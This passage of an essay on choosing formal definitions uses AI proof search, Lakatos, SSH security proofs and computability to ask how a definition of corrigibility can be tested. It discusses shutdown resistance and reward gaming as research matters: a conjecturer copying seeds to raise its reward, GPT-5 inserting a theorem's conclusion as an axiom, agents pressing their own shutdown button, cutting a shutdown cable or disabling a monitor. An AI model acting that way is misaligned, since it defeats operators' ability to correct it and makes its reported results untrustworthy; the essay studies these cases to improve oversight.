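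The Guide had only a small effect on the solver. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually solve 67.1% of the target theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They treat differences below 1.1 percentage points with caution, and this one is only 1.6 points. Even without the Guide, the solver did better than it did with an untrained conjecturer.

*CompassPlay* (2026) tried rewarding conjectures for their training value instead of their difficulty. Its conjecturer receives a seed theorem that the solver has already proved. The reward is higher when the conjecture's proof would change the solver's parameters in a direction closer to that of the change from the seed's proof. Repeating the seed is an easy way to get a high score, and by iteration 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies of their seeds. Many changed only the names of the variables or of the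 theorem. Under an ordinary difficulty reward, the share of near-copies had fallen below 1% by iteration 40.

Copying fell to less than 0.5% when the reward was multiplied by a measure of how much the conjecture's wording differs from the seed's. After 150 iterations, the corrected system had solved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 for the system using the difficulty reward, and it reached that system's total with 40% less computing time. Over iterations 15 to 115, the corrected system led the difficulty reward by an average of 13.6 theorems, while the version that copied led it by only 3.1. These results come from one run per method.

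In both experiments the conjectures changed drastically, but the number of solved theorems barely changed. The conjectures were only practice problems, and the researchers measured success on theorems from an existing dataset. If the goal had been to produce conjectures, a collection that was 96% copies would have been almost worthless. The number of solved theorems wouldn't have revealed the copying, which the researchers found by examining the conjectures.

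These systems also penalize easy proofs in their rewards, unlike the search for definitions of corrigibility described earlier. A similar penalty in that search would exclude definitions that every agent or no agent satisfies, since the proofs are trivial. But it could favour definitions with needless clauses that lengthen the proof, and those might be no more faithful.

### Measuring what is interesting

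In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) searched for a better reward. They introduced FERMAT, an environment in which a program builds its own definitions. One of its rules adds "there exists" to an existing definition. It can turn "x times z equals y" into "there exists a z such that x times z equals y", which means that x divides y. Other rules negate definitions, combine them or turn them into conjectures, which an automated prover then tries to settle.

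The rules can produce far too many definitions to explore, so the program needs a measure of interestingness to decide which ones to develop. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write such measures as short Python programs, tested them, and asked it for new versions of the best ones. In one variant, EvoAbstract, the language model also extracts useful pieces of code from successful measures for reuse in later ones. The researchers scored each measure by how many items the program rediscovered from a list made by people. The number theory list had 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems based on a textbook, and the list for a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements) had 67.

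| Measure of interestingness | Items found, starting from basic arithmetic | Items found, finite field |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Fewest construction steps, the best hand-written measure | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Written by GPT-4o without further search (average) | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Evolved | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved with reusable code (EvoAbstract) | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Starting from basic arithmetic, the program used the evolved measures to find concepts including powers and prime numbers. It found 24 items on the list, a large improvement over the hand-written measures from HR, but still only 13% of the list. It also had difficulty finding the conjectures on the list. Some of the best measures rated the concept "equals" too highly, which led to many redundant or vacuous statements. The scoring may have allowed this, because it gave a point for each item on the list and subtracted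 nothing for anything else the program produced.

The list gave this search an outside standard, which was available because number theory is old and its textbooks record which concepts turned out to matter. Nobody could compile such a list for corrigibility, so a measure of interestingness for that field would need another source.

When people supply the definitions, language models can find theorems that mathematicians value. In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025), researchers gave models several topological concepts that weren't in Mathlib, and the models rediscovered an important published theorem about them. Judging definitions seems harder than finding theorems about them.

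Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, measured this difference in Mathlib. Its contributors list the main results and definitions in many files, which shows what they consider important. Gangloff predicted these choices from properties such as the length of a statement and the depth of its proof. Given a theorem listed as a main result and one that wasn't, the method ranked the listed one higher 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only the ratio of proof length to statement length, which resembles Dong and Ma's filter, gave 69%.

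For definitions, the same kinds of property achieved only 61%, and a language model judge achieved 55%. The amount of later work that used a definition was a better guide, at 68%. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible, and that one can't tell from a definition's form how useful it will be. The judging models date from 2024, so current ones might do better. Later use is closer to what Carnap called fruitfulness than to similarity with an informal concept, so even predicting it perfectly wouldn't show that a definition is faithful.

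Gangloff also tested whether the method could pick a valued theorem out of a group of close variants. A language model wrote narrower, weaker, more general and trivial versions of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. Without clues from the surrounding text, the method ranked the original first in 33% of the groups, compared with 21% for random choice. When Gangloff left one type of variant out of the training data, the method performed close to chance on that type.

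These were variants of theorems, but someone choosing among twenty similar definitions of corrigibility has much the same problem and no record of later use to consult. Gangloff suggests that a system could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. The theorems would then help select the definition, which is sometimes legitimate and sometimes circular.

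## When is it right to choose a definition for the theorems it yields?

Mathematicians often choose a definition because it lets them prove something, and some of the most useful concepts in mathematics began that way. A proof search that adjusts its definitions until a proof goes through may be doing what good mathematicians do, but faster. This is probably the best objection to the worry that AI proof search favours convenient definitions over faithful ones, though its strength depends on the field.

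The idea behind it owes most to the philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) follows a conjecture about solid shapes through a series of attempted proofs and counterexamples. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, explains that Lakatos's central thesis was that a proof can help improve a conjecture as well as establish it. When a proof fails on some example, the failure often shows which concept was missing.

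### Cauchy's theorem

Lakatos's other main example comes from calculus. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that the limit of a convergent sequence of continuous functions is continuous. (He stated it for infinite sums, which is equivalent.) A function f is continuous at a point a if f(x) is as close to f(a) as we like whenever x is close enough to a.

In modern notation the argument runs as follows. Suppose the continuous functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on converge to f at every point. Then for any n,

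|f(x) − f(a)| ≤ |f(x) − fₙ(x)| + |fₙ(x) − fₙ(a)| + |fₙ(a) − f(a)|.

For large n, the first and last terms on the right are small because the sequence converges. With n fixed, the middle term is small when x is close to a, because fₙ is continuous. So f(x) is close to f(a), and f is continuous.

The conclusion is false. For example, each function fₙ(x) = xⁿ is continuous for x from 0 to 1. As n grows, xⁿ shrinks towards 0 if x is less than 1, but 1ⁿ is always 1. The limit is therefore 0 everywhere except at x = 1, where it jumps to 1.

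The mistake is in the words "for large n", because how large n must be depends on x. Getting xⁿ below 0.01 takes n = 44 at x = 0.9, n = 459 at x = 0.99 and n = 4,603 at x = 0.999. The proof fixes n and then moves x towards a = 1, but that n stops being large enough as x gets closer to 1. The proof needs a single n that works for every x, and ordinary convergence doesn't guarantee one.

Writing out this requirement gives a new concept:

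- The sequence converges *pointwise* if, for every ε > 0 and every x, there is an N such that |fₙ(x) − f(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N.
- The sequence converges *uniformly* if, for every ε > 0, there is an N such that |fₙ(x) − f(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N and every x.

Uniform convergence changes only the order of the choices. N is chosen before x, so it can't depend on x. Cauchy's proof is correct if "converges" is replaced with "converges uniformly". For instance, the proof applies to xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 0.9, because xⁿ is never larger than 0.9ⁿ there.

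Lakatos called a concept found in this way *proof-generated*. Uniform convergence is the condition under which a particular proof works, so mathematicians chose it for the theorem it yields. They didn't arrive at it by reflecting on what people ordinarily meant by convergence.

### Definitions that only keep counterexamples out

Lakatos didn't approve of every change that saves a theorem. The counterexample that mathematicians of the time discussed was a sum noted by Niels Henrik Abel:

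sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Each term is continuous, but the total is x/2 between −π and π and jumps at π. Abel's response, on the account that Currie gives, was to state such theorems only for functions that can be written as power series, which are sums of multiples of 1, x, x², x³ and so on. This excludes the counterexample along with many functions for which the theorem holds. For example, the sum

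cos x + ¼ cos 2x + ⅑ cos 3x + …

converges uniformly and is continuous everywhere, but it has a corner at x = 0, so no power series can represent it there. Lakatos called this kind of retreat *exception-barring*. In 1847 Philipp Ludwig Seidel instead went back to Cauchy's proof, looked for the step that the counterexample broke, and made that step a condition of the theorem. Lakatos's name for this is *lemma-incorporation*.

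*Monster-barring* is a cruder defence, in which someone protects a theorem by declaring that a counterexample doesn't count. Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube satisfies it, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) points out that V − E + F is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. A monster-barrer replies that these aren't really polyhedra. Taken to its limit, this means defining a polyhedron as a solid with flat faces for which V − E + F = 2, which makes counterexamples impossible.

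A better repair is to restrict the formula to surfaces that can be stretched flat on a plane after one face is removed, as Cauchy's proof requires. This includes the cube but excludes the picture frame. We can check whether a surface meets this condition without counting its vertices, edges and faces, so the restricted theorem is not true merely by definition.

The same test separates good and bad repairs of Cauchy's theorem about limits. The quickest way to exclude every counterexample is to consider only sequences "whose limit is continuous", but that assumes the conclusion. Requiring uniform convergence also excludes some sequences with continuous limits. For example, the functions n²x(1 − x)ⁿ, for x between 0 and 1, tend to 0 at every point but don't converge uniformly. But someone can prove that a sequence converges uniformly without knowing whether its limit is continuous, and then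 use the theorem to show that it is.

DeMillo and Lipton use Euler's formula to ask who will check the definitions behind computer-checked proofs. They argue that people refine definitions by reading proofs and finding out where they break, which requires proofs that people can read. This seems right, since Seidel could find the hidden condition only because Cauchy had given an argument with steps a person could examine. Their separate prediction, that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, was already wrong when they wrote it. According to the former research mathematician David Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, the company Math Inc produced a Lean proof early in 2026 of the results on sphere packing that had won Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

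An automated prover could in principle do what Seidel did and, when a proof gets stuck, report which extra condition would complete it. When GPT-5 added axioms to locked translations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, it usually added the conclusion itself, which is like defining polyhedra by Euler's formula. But sometimes it added unstated common knowledge, which is much closer to finding a hidden lemma. Those cases would have been useful results if the model had presented them as theorems with an extra condition.

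Adding conditions has a drawback even when people do it well. Currie observes that the picture frame satisfies the repaired version of Euler's formula trivially, because that version no longer applies to it. If the goal was to understand polyhedra in general, the repair leaves out an interesting case. Mathematicians later did better with the formula V − E + F = 2 − 2g for a solid with g tunnels and no cavities, which gives 0 for the frame. They found it by broadening the concept of a polyhedron, which a monster-barrer would have narrowed.

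Currie finds no rule in Lakatos for when to stop stretching a concept. Someone could insist on counting continuous functions as polyhedra and then ask how many edges they have. Currie's best answer is that worthwhile stretching leads to interesting new conjectures, which he concedes is hardly satisfactory.

### Evidence that a definition is fruitful

Tappenden, in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, gives a fuller answer, using a definition that looks at first like a trick. For an odd prime p, the *Legendre symbol* (n/p) is

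- 1, if some square leaves the same remainder as n when divided by p, and p does not divide n;
- −1, if no square does;
- 0, if p divides n.

For instance, (2/7) = 1, because 3² = 9 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. But (3/7) = −1, because the squares leave only the remainders 0, 1, 2 and 4.

The symbol shortens a famous theorem called quadratic reciprocity. Given two different odd primes p and q, one can ask whether p leaves the same remainder as a square on division by q, and also whether q does on division by p. The theorem is that the two answers agree unless p and q both leave remainder 3 on division by 4, in which case they differ. With the symbol, this becomes one equation:

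(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4).

For 3 and 7, the left side is −1 × 1 = −1, and the right side is (−1)³ = −1. The symbol also shortens proofs. Gauss's first proof of the theorem had eight cases, which Dirichlet reduced to two using a slight generalization of the symbol.

A sceptic could object that nothing has really become simpler, because the cases are now in the definition of the symbol. Anyone can unify things by contriving a concept that covers them. Tappenden's example is a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn, based on the concept of being a milkshake or Saturn.

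His reply is that mathematicians can investigate whether a concept is rigged, and they have done so for the Legendre symbol. The symbol of a product turns out to be the product of the symbols, so (mn/p) = (m/p)(n/p). Stronger evidence comes from the almost 200 years number theorists spent extending quadratic reciprocity to cubes, higher powers and other number systems. The general law they eventually found depends on a function called the Artin symbol, which is the Legendre symbol in the case of ordinary squares, and nobody could have designed the original definition to produce that result.

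Uniform convergence has similar evidence in its favour. The functions n²x(1 − x)ⁿ tend to 0 at every point of [0, 1], but the area under each curve is n²/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which tends to 1. The limit of the areas therefore differs from the area under the limit, which could not happen if the functions converged uniformly. Cauchy's theorem is not about areas, yet the condition that repairs its proof also prevents this failure. Lakatos made such discoveries a stage of his method. *Another case-study in the method of proofs and refutations* (2015), an appendix in a reissue of his book, describes examining the proofs of other theorems to see whether the new concept appears there too. If it appears in several proofs, it is probably important.

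The history gives some further support, although it is less tidy than Lakatos's version. According to Viertel (2020), *The development of the concept of uniform convergence in Karl Weierstrass's lectures*, Weierstrass, who did most to establish the concept, seems to have developed it without reference to Cauchy's theorem or Seidel's repair. Historians often date his version to a paper of 1841, but Viertel doubts this because the published text uses notation that Weierstrass adopted only decades later. The first reliable trace is in a student's notes from 1861. There Weierstrass wanted to know when one may differentiate an infinite sum term by term, so he first asked when the sum is continuous. He was therefore working partly on Cauchy's question, and the two discoveries aren't fully independent, but he had a different reason for asking it.

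In each of these cases, the evidence for the definition played no part in choosing it, much as Biau recommends fresh data for statistical estimates. If a definition was chosen because it makes theorem A provable, the proof of A is little evidence for it. It is stronger evidence if the definition later helps prove theorems B and C, especially in areas its inventor wasn't thinking about. So when a search proposes a definition and one theorem, there is very little evidence for the definition until the search reuses it in unrelated proofs.

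But evidence of fruitfulness, one of Carnap's criteria, is still not evidence of fidelity. Tappenden's other main example makes this clear. Schoolchildren learn that a number greater than 1 is prime if only 1 and the number itself divide it. Another definition is that p is prime if, whenever p divides a product bc, it divides b or c. The two pick out the same whole numbers. They come apart among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. There

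6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5),

and 2 divides the product on the right without dividing either factor. Yet 2 can't be broken down any further, so it is prime in the school sense and not in the other. Number theorists gave the word "prime" to the second definition, because the most important facts about primes depend on it, and renamed the school property "irreducible".

This was a good decision, and it had no downside, because nobody needed 2 to be prime among those numbers. Two definitions of corrigibility could likewise agree about every AI system that now exists and disagree about more capable ones. But the people who operate the more capable systems would need the definition under which they can still correct them, even if the other definition yields better theorems.

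### When a hard theorem no longer needs a good concept

Lakatos's and Tappenden's examples involve human mathematicians, who have trouble proving hard theorems without good concepts. Bessis argues that AI weakens this connection between good concepts and proof.

He describes a theorem in his own work that was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding a framework that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later became the key ingredient in his solution of an old conjecture. The solution made his reputation, but he regards it as much the smaller achievement. He also found that his new concept was essentially equivalent to an existing construction in a distant branch of mathematics, which he took as a sign of its value. He quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who spent two or three years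 finding the correct definition of an object called a diamond among many close variants. Scholze thinks that nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought, and that mathematicians have to find problems that require a new concept.

Mathematicians mostly gave credit for theorems anyway, and Bessis thinks this worked well for a long time. Theorems are easier to judge than concepts, and a person who solved a famous problem had almost certainly needed a new idea to do it, but an AI system may not need one. Bessis cites the mathematician Daniel Litt on a set of research problems that AI companies attempted in February 2026. Litt found that human authors often introduced useful new objects and terminology, while the models usually carried on without doing so. Newer systems may behave differently.

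If Bessis is right, the history of mathematics is a poor guide to the correlation between good definitions and provable theorems in an AI search. The two were positively correlated when people wrote the definitions, partly because people got stuck when their concepts were bad. A prover that can complete a long, ugly argument will also succeed with a bad definition, so its success is weaker evidence that the definition is good. As found earlier, a stronger prover is less biased towards convenient definitions. It discards fewer good definitions because their proofs are hard, but it also discards fewer bad ones.

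Bessis imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he didn't expect exactly that to happen. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis with about 17 million lines of Lean. Hadari and Koberda (2026) report in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified a day later that the code proved the standard statement. People had fixed that statement long before, so the theorem is exactly what mathematicians wanted. But the proof's success is little evidence of whether any new definitions in the code are worth keeping.

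Hadari and Koberda propose building separate communities of AI mathematicians with different abilities, concepts and goals, and seeing which concepts recur. If most of the communities invented uniform convergence, that would suggest it isn't an accident of European history. But the communities would also have to differ in how they reward results, or they might all settle on the same convenient definition.

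### The proof of security for SSH

In other fields, we can't change the concept to suit the theorems. A definition of security can be elegant and fruitful and still be bad if attackers can read people's passwords on a system that meets it.

SSH (Secure Shell) is the usual way to log in to a remote computer over a network that others may be watching. In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) found that SSH's encryption method was insecure as specified. They proposed several small changes and proved that the modified versions satisfied new definitions of privacy and integrity.

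Definitions of this kind describe a game. For privacy, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encrypted copy of one, and may also send altered ciphertexts to the receiver and observe the response. The scheme is private if no attacker with realistic resources can identify the encrypted message much more reliably than by guessing. Whether a scheme counts as private therefore depends partly on how the game models the receiver. In the 2002 model, the receiver was given a complete ciphertext and returned either the message or a single error symbol.

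Real SSH software did more than that. *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) describes attacks that used the difference to recover pieces of encrypted messages from OpenSSH, which ran on more than 80% of SSH servers at the time. Each packet began with an encrypted length field. The receiving computer had to decrypt this field and act on it before it could check whether the packet was genuine. How much data the computer waited for, and how it reported a failure, therefore revealed something about the decrypted contents.

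The attack was slow. Each attempt had about a 1 in 16,000 chance of recovering 14 bits of a chosen block and about a 1 in 260,000 chance of recovering 32 bits, and each failure closed the connection. Albrecht and colleagues recovered 14 bits several times against unmodified software, but recovered 32 bits only after altering the server to make success more likely. Still, the privacy definition was meant to prevent an attacker from even telling which of two known messages was encrypted, and recovering any text is a worse failure than that.

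The 2002 model left out three relevant features: the length field, the arrival of data in pieces, and the differences between error messages. Bellare and colleagues had recognised that decryption could fail in several ways, but their formal receiver reported every failure in the same way. People make simplifications like this in almost any model, and this one probably looked harmless.

OpenSSH used the original scheme rather than a repaired version. But Albrecht and colleagues showed that one of the four versions with a security proof would have been at least as vulnerable if implemented there in the natural way. The other three resisted the attack. All four proofs were correct, so they could not be used to tell which version would fail.

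In a draft standard, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) told programmers that software with the recommended changes would "provably resist" several classes of attack. The finished standard used a technique called counter mode, one of the versions that withstood attack. So the advice was good, but the proof alone was not enough reason to trust it.

Paterson and Watson (2010) then revised the model in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*. In their version, data can arrive a piece at a time and wait in a buffer, and what the receiver does next can depend on what it has already decrypted. They proved counter mode secure under this stronger definition, and described the 2009 attacks as partially invalidating the original analysis. The failed proof thus led fairly directly to a better definition, much as Abel's counterexample led to uniform convergence. But in this case the definition had to match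 a real receiver, so Paterson and Watson couldn't have defined SSH to exclude software with a length field.

Other researchers generalized the model in 2012, and Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues had to correct and extend it again in 2016, in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*. They used the revised model to prove privacy and integrity for three newer encryption methods in OpenSSH. They also found that OpenSSH's patch for the 2009 attack had left a related weakness, which an attacker could exploit by measuring time instead of counting data. A scan of the internet in late 2015 found about 131,000 OpenSSH servers still open to the original attack, and about 886,000 servers running another program, Dropbear, open to a variant of it.

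### The dispute over provable security

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised this style of research in a series of papers since the mid-2000s. They object to the phrase "provable security" because the proofs are conditional. A typical proof shows that breaking a scheme, in the sense of a particular definition, would be about as hard as solving another problem believed to be hard. In *Another Look at Security Definitions*, they argue that researchers have been surprisingly uncertain about which definitions are right, and that even elegant ones leave out many types of attack. For example, the usual definition of security for digital signatures concerns whether an attacker can forge a signature that passes the check for someone else's key. It doesn't cover an attacker who constructs their own new key to fit someone else's genuine signature, which could let them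 claim to have signed the message.

Defenders of the field replied that this is a reason to improve definitions, not to do without them. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Oded Goldreich defended rigorous definitions and proofs as the basis of the subject and attributed the criticism to misunderstandings. Ivan Damgård accepted that people often misread what a security proof establishes, and asked theorists and practitioners to be more careful about it.

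The SSH case supports part of each position. Koblitz and Menezes are right that a correct proof can give people confidence in a scheme that fails in practice. But because the 2002 definition was explicit, Albrecht and colleagues could identify exactly which behaviour it omitted, and the next definition could include that behaviour. An informal claim that SSH was "secure" would have been harder to correct. Albrecht and colleagues value security proofs, but they ask how anyone knows that a proved change fixes the protocol, and the proof can't show that it does.

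### Corrigibility as a fixed target

Corrigibility is more like security than like convergence. Operators want to be able to stop and correct a system, and they will still want this even if some other property yields better theorems. Agent foundations researchers therefore can't choose a definition of corrigibility for its theorems as freely as number theorists could choose a definition of "prime".

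Researchers can still use Lakatos's method, as long as they keep track of where they put the new condition. Soares and colleagues found that a utility-indifferent agent would build an arm to press its own shutdown button when a coin landed tails. A researcher could find that the argument for indifference works only if the agent can't learn anything relevant except whether somebody has pressed the button, and add that as a condition. The result is a true theorem with an assumption that an engineer can compare with a real system, and will usually find to be false. If the researcher instead puts the condition into the definition of corrigibility, or into a model that contains no coins, the theorem sounds much stronger and the engineer has no assumption to check. Mathematicians avoided this problem with Cauchy's theorem by giving uniform convergence a separate name and keeping the old definition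 of convergence, so xⁿ still counted as convergent.

Cryptographers also have a fixed target, but criminals profit from finding what a definition left out, and researchers build careers on finding it first. The gap in the SSH model still lasted about seven years, though anyone could download the software and examine it. Agent foundations has fewer people looking for such gaps and less for them to examine. For example, everyone who read Max Harms's formula for corrigibility seems to have missed its flaw. OpenSSH's developers could release a patch after the attack, but if operators learn that a definition of corrigibility was wrong only when a powerful system resists correction, it may be too late to fix the system.

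Altair's critic would object that the field doesn't have to wait for powerful systems, because people can already experiment on current AI models. This is partly right, since Hudson has tested whether language models with a corrigible goal disable a monitor, and the 2015 work on corrigibility didn't have that kind of feedback.

Such a test is harder to interpret as evidence about a definition. Albrecht and colleagues could check in OpenSSH's source code which steps the receiver carried out, so when the attack worked, they knew that the flaw was in the security model. A language model has no utility function that anyone can read. If Hudson's models had gone on disabling the monitor, the definition might have been wrong, or the models might not have adopted the goal in the prompt. Their good behaviour is equally ambiguous. An agent that blocks shutdown signals can also satisfy Hudson's definition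 of corrigibility, and an experiment can't reveal this flaw unless it lets the agent block them.

Simple simulated agents avoid the problem, because a programmer can write one that maximizes a stated utility function exactly. Given a coin and the parts for an arm, a program that maximizes the utility-indifference formula will build the arm, and we can observe this without advanced AI. Such simulations can refute a definition as decisively as the SSH attack did. But they contain only the situations somebody thought to include, so they would probably have missed the coin if nobody had thought of it.

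Current AI systems make some empirical tests possible. In 2015 the agent that left the stop command out of its machinery software was a thought experiment. AI systems now write large programs and direct other agents, so researchers can measure how often the software these systems build obeys a shutdown command, including when obeying slows the task. A poor result would show that the system lacks something operators want. It would count against a particular definition of corrigibility only if the researchers also had reason to believe the system satisfied that definition.

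## How can a definition be tested against the concept it stands for?

A proof checker can't compare a definition with an informal idea. But people can often predict from the idea alone what should follow from a faithful definition, and then check those predictions. The tests below run roughly from weakest to strongest. Several use prime numbers, because everyone agrees which numbers are prime, so it is easy to see what mistakes a test would catch.

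### Clear cases

The easiest test is to apply the definition to examples that nobody disputes. A definition of "prime", for instance, should include 2, 3, 5 and 7 and exclude 1, 4 and 9. Smith (2010) observes in *Squeezing arguments* that people learn many concepts from a rough explanation and a few clear positive and negative examples.

Even testing a definition on one familiar example can catch a serious error. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early attempt to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity in the proof checker Isabelle. No number satisfied its definition of "prime", so the theorem was vacuous. Checking whether 2 met the definition would have exposed the error.

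Suppose someone defines n as prime if n is greater than 1 and divides 2ⁿ − 2. This agrees with the usual definition for every number up to 340, so testing the first 300 numbers would reveal no error. The definition fails at 341, which divides 2³⁴¹ − 2 but equals 11 × 31. DeDeo and Duede conclude that stress-testing a definition gives only inductive evidence. They quote a leader of the Lean project on sphere packing, who warns that some errors "don't get caught till you try something very bizarre or very deep".

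A system that cuts its shutdown cable is clearly not corrigible, and neither is an agent that builds an arm to press its own button. The clearly corrigible systems tend to be simple programs that an operator can switch off. People agree much less about which capable agents are corrigible, though these are the agents that matter.

### Something that satisfies the definition

A researcher can also ask for a proof that at least one object satisfies the definition. Clear positive cases usually provide such an object, but a theorem with several assumptions needs its own check, because each assumption may be satisfiable even if they can't all hold together. For example, no even number greater than 2 is prime.

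Lean's conventions can hide such a gap. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen give an example that amounts to letting n be the smallest natural number that is not a sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, since every natural number m equals m + 0. But Lean's standard function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function compiles, and one can then prove facts about 1/(n + 1), which Lean takes to be 1. If the task had required a proof that the set has a member, the translation would have failed.

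This test can't detect a definition that is too loose, so it helps to also ask for an object that doesn't satisfy the definition. The example that does satisfy it has to be relevant. A machine that never does anything may satisfy a definition of corrigibility, but we would learn little from that about whether a useful agent could. Soares and colleagues guarded against this with their fifth desideratum, which requires the agent to pursue its normal goal when nobody interferes.

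### Expected lemmas

Before looking for proofs of the main theorem, a researcher can write down simpler facts that ought to hold if the definition is right. One such fact about primes is that if a prime divides bc, it divides b or c. Under the definition based on 2ⁿ − 2, this fails for 341, which divides 11 × 31 but neither factor. A program that searches for counterexamples can find this one without anyone suspecting 341 in advance.

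But a list of lemmas can also be too short to rule out a wrong definition. Suppose the researcher adds that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor. Both facts hold under a definition that makes 1 the only prime, since 1 divides everything. A test on clear cases rejects that definition, so a definition that passes the harder test on lemmas should still be tested on clear cases.

### Attempts at refutation

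An automated prover can also try to prove that an expected lemma, or the main theorem, is false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses the extreme value theorem as an example. The theorem states that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set (such as an interval that includes its endpoints) has a maximum there. One faulty Lean version omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes it false for the empty set, so an attempt to refute it should succeed.

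The other faulty version states that for every y in the set there is an x in the set with f(y) ≤ f(x). This reverses the order of "for every" and "there is" and makes the statement trivially true, because x can equal y. Trying to refute it therefore can't reveal the mistake, but a prover could still expose it by proving the statement again without assuming that f is continuous. The real theorem is false without that assumption, so a version that doesn't need it must be misstated.

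To test a definition of corrigibility, a researcher could ask the prover to construct an agent that satisfies the definition and also disables its off switch. If the prover succeeds, the definition needs to be revised. If it fails, the definition may be sound, or the model may be too small to contain the problem, like the model without a coin.

### Independent definitions of computability

In the early 1930s mathematicians had an informal idea of a function that a person could compute by following fixed rules, one step at a time, without ingenuity. They needed an exact definition to prove that some problems cannot be solved this way, and within a few years they had several. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion from Jacques Herbrand, described functions that one can calculate from a system of equations. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for building functions out of other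 functions. Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. By 1937 Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that all three definitions pick out the same functions.

This is stronger evidence than a few lemmas, because the three definitions start from such different ideas that they are unlikely to share a mistake by chance.

Two definitions can still agree and both be wrong. For example, one definition allows only programs in which each loop's number of repetitions is set before the loop starts. These programs compute exactly the *primitive recursive* functions, which mathematicians had already defined using equations. But neither definition covers everything computable. In the 1920s Wilhelm Ackermann found a function that a person can compute by hand, given enough time, but that grows too fast to be primitive recursive. Gödel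 rejected Church's proposal at first, until Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating persuaded him.

Ten definitions of corrigibility from one AI system would not be independent in this sense, especially if its developers had rewarded it for proofs of the same theorem. The definitions people have proposed already disagree. For example, an agent that blocks its own shutdown signals can satisfy Hudson's definition but violates the desiderata of Soares and colleagues.

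### Kreisel's squeezing argument

The logician Georg Kreisel set out a way to connect an informal concept more tightly with formal ones in his 1967 paper "Informal rigour and completeness proofs". According to *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021), this method still plays a role in debates about logical consequence.

Kreisel's concept was the logical validity of sentences in first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "for every" and "there is"). Informally, a sentence is valid if it is true no matter how we interpret its non-logical words. For example, "if someone admires everyone, then everyone has an admirer" stays true if "admires" means "is taller than" or anything else.

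Textbooks define a sentence as valid if it is true in every *model*, where a model is a set of objects together with an interpretation of the words. This definition doesn't obviously match the informal idea of validity. Some interpretations are about collections too large to be sets, such as the collection of all sets, and a sentence might be true in every model but false under one of those interpretations.

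Kreisel's argument has three steps:

1. If the standard rules of proof yield a sentence, the sentence is informally valid. The rules start from valid sentences and preserve truth under any interpretation at all.
2. If a sentence is informally valid, it is true in every model, because each model is one of the possible interpretations.
3. If a sentence is true in every model, the standard rules yield it. This is Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929.

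The steps form a circle, so provability, informal validity and truth in every model must apply to exactly the same sentences.

A proof checker can verify only the third step. The other steps are judgements about the informal concept, but people need to agree on only one direction of each, which is easier than agreeing that a definition matches the concept exactly.

People can still reject those judgements. Someone who thinks a valid argument's premises must be relevant to its conclusion will deny the first step, because the standard rules allow anything to follow from a contradiction. The argument also shows only that the concepts apply to the same things, not that they mean the same thing. In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), Smith draws this distinction about Church's thesis, the claim that Turing's machines compute every function that is computable in the informal sense. He thinks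 a squeezing argument can establish the thesis informally, but concedes that this is a minority view.

A similar argument for corrigibility would need a strict condition that everyone accepts as sufficient, a loose condition that everyone accepts as necessary, and a theorem that the loose condition implies the strict one. The loose condition could be that the system halts whenever it receives a shutdown command. The strict one could be that it halts whenever its operators try to send a command, and never affects whether they try. The theorem is false for this pair, because the system that cuts its cable meets the loose condition but not the strict one. Researchers could tighten the loose condition and relax the strict one, checking each time that people still accept them. But corrigibility may be too vague for the two conditions ever to become equivalent.

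### When a proof is evidence for the definition

Buzzard's remark about the classification of finite simple groups suggests a test that takes much less work: seeing whether an AI system can prove the theorem. The classification states that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The formal statement that Axiom's system proved is in Tau Ceti, a library written by AI systems. According to Xena, the statement's file draws on over 250,000 lines of the library, including the roughly 5,600 that contain the definitions.

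A mistake in the definition of one sporadic group would most likely make the formal statement false, since the real group would then be missing from the list. It couldn't easily weaken the theorem, because such a definition normally describes just one group.

The proof is weaker evidence about the definitions of the infinite families, because a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove. The proof would also be worth little if "simple" were defined so strictly that hardly any group qualified, but people have checked Mathlib's definition.

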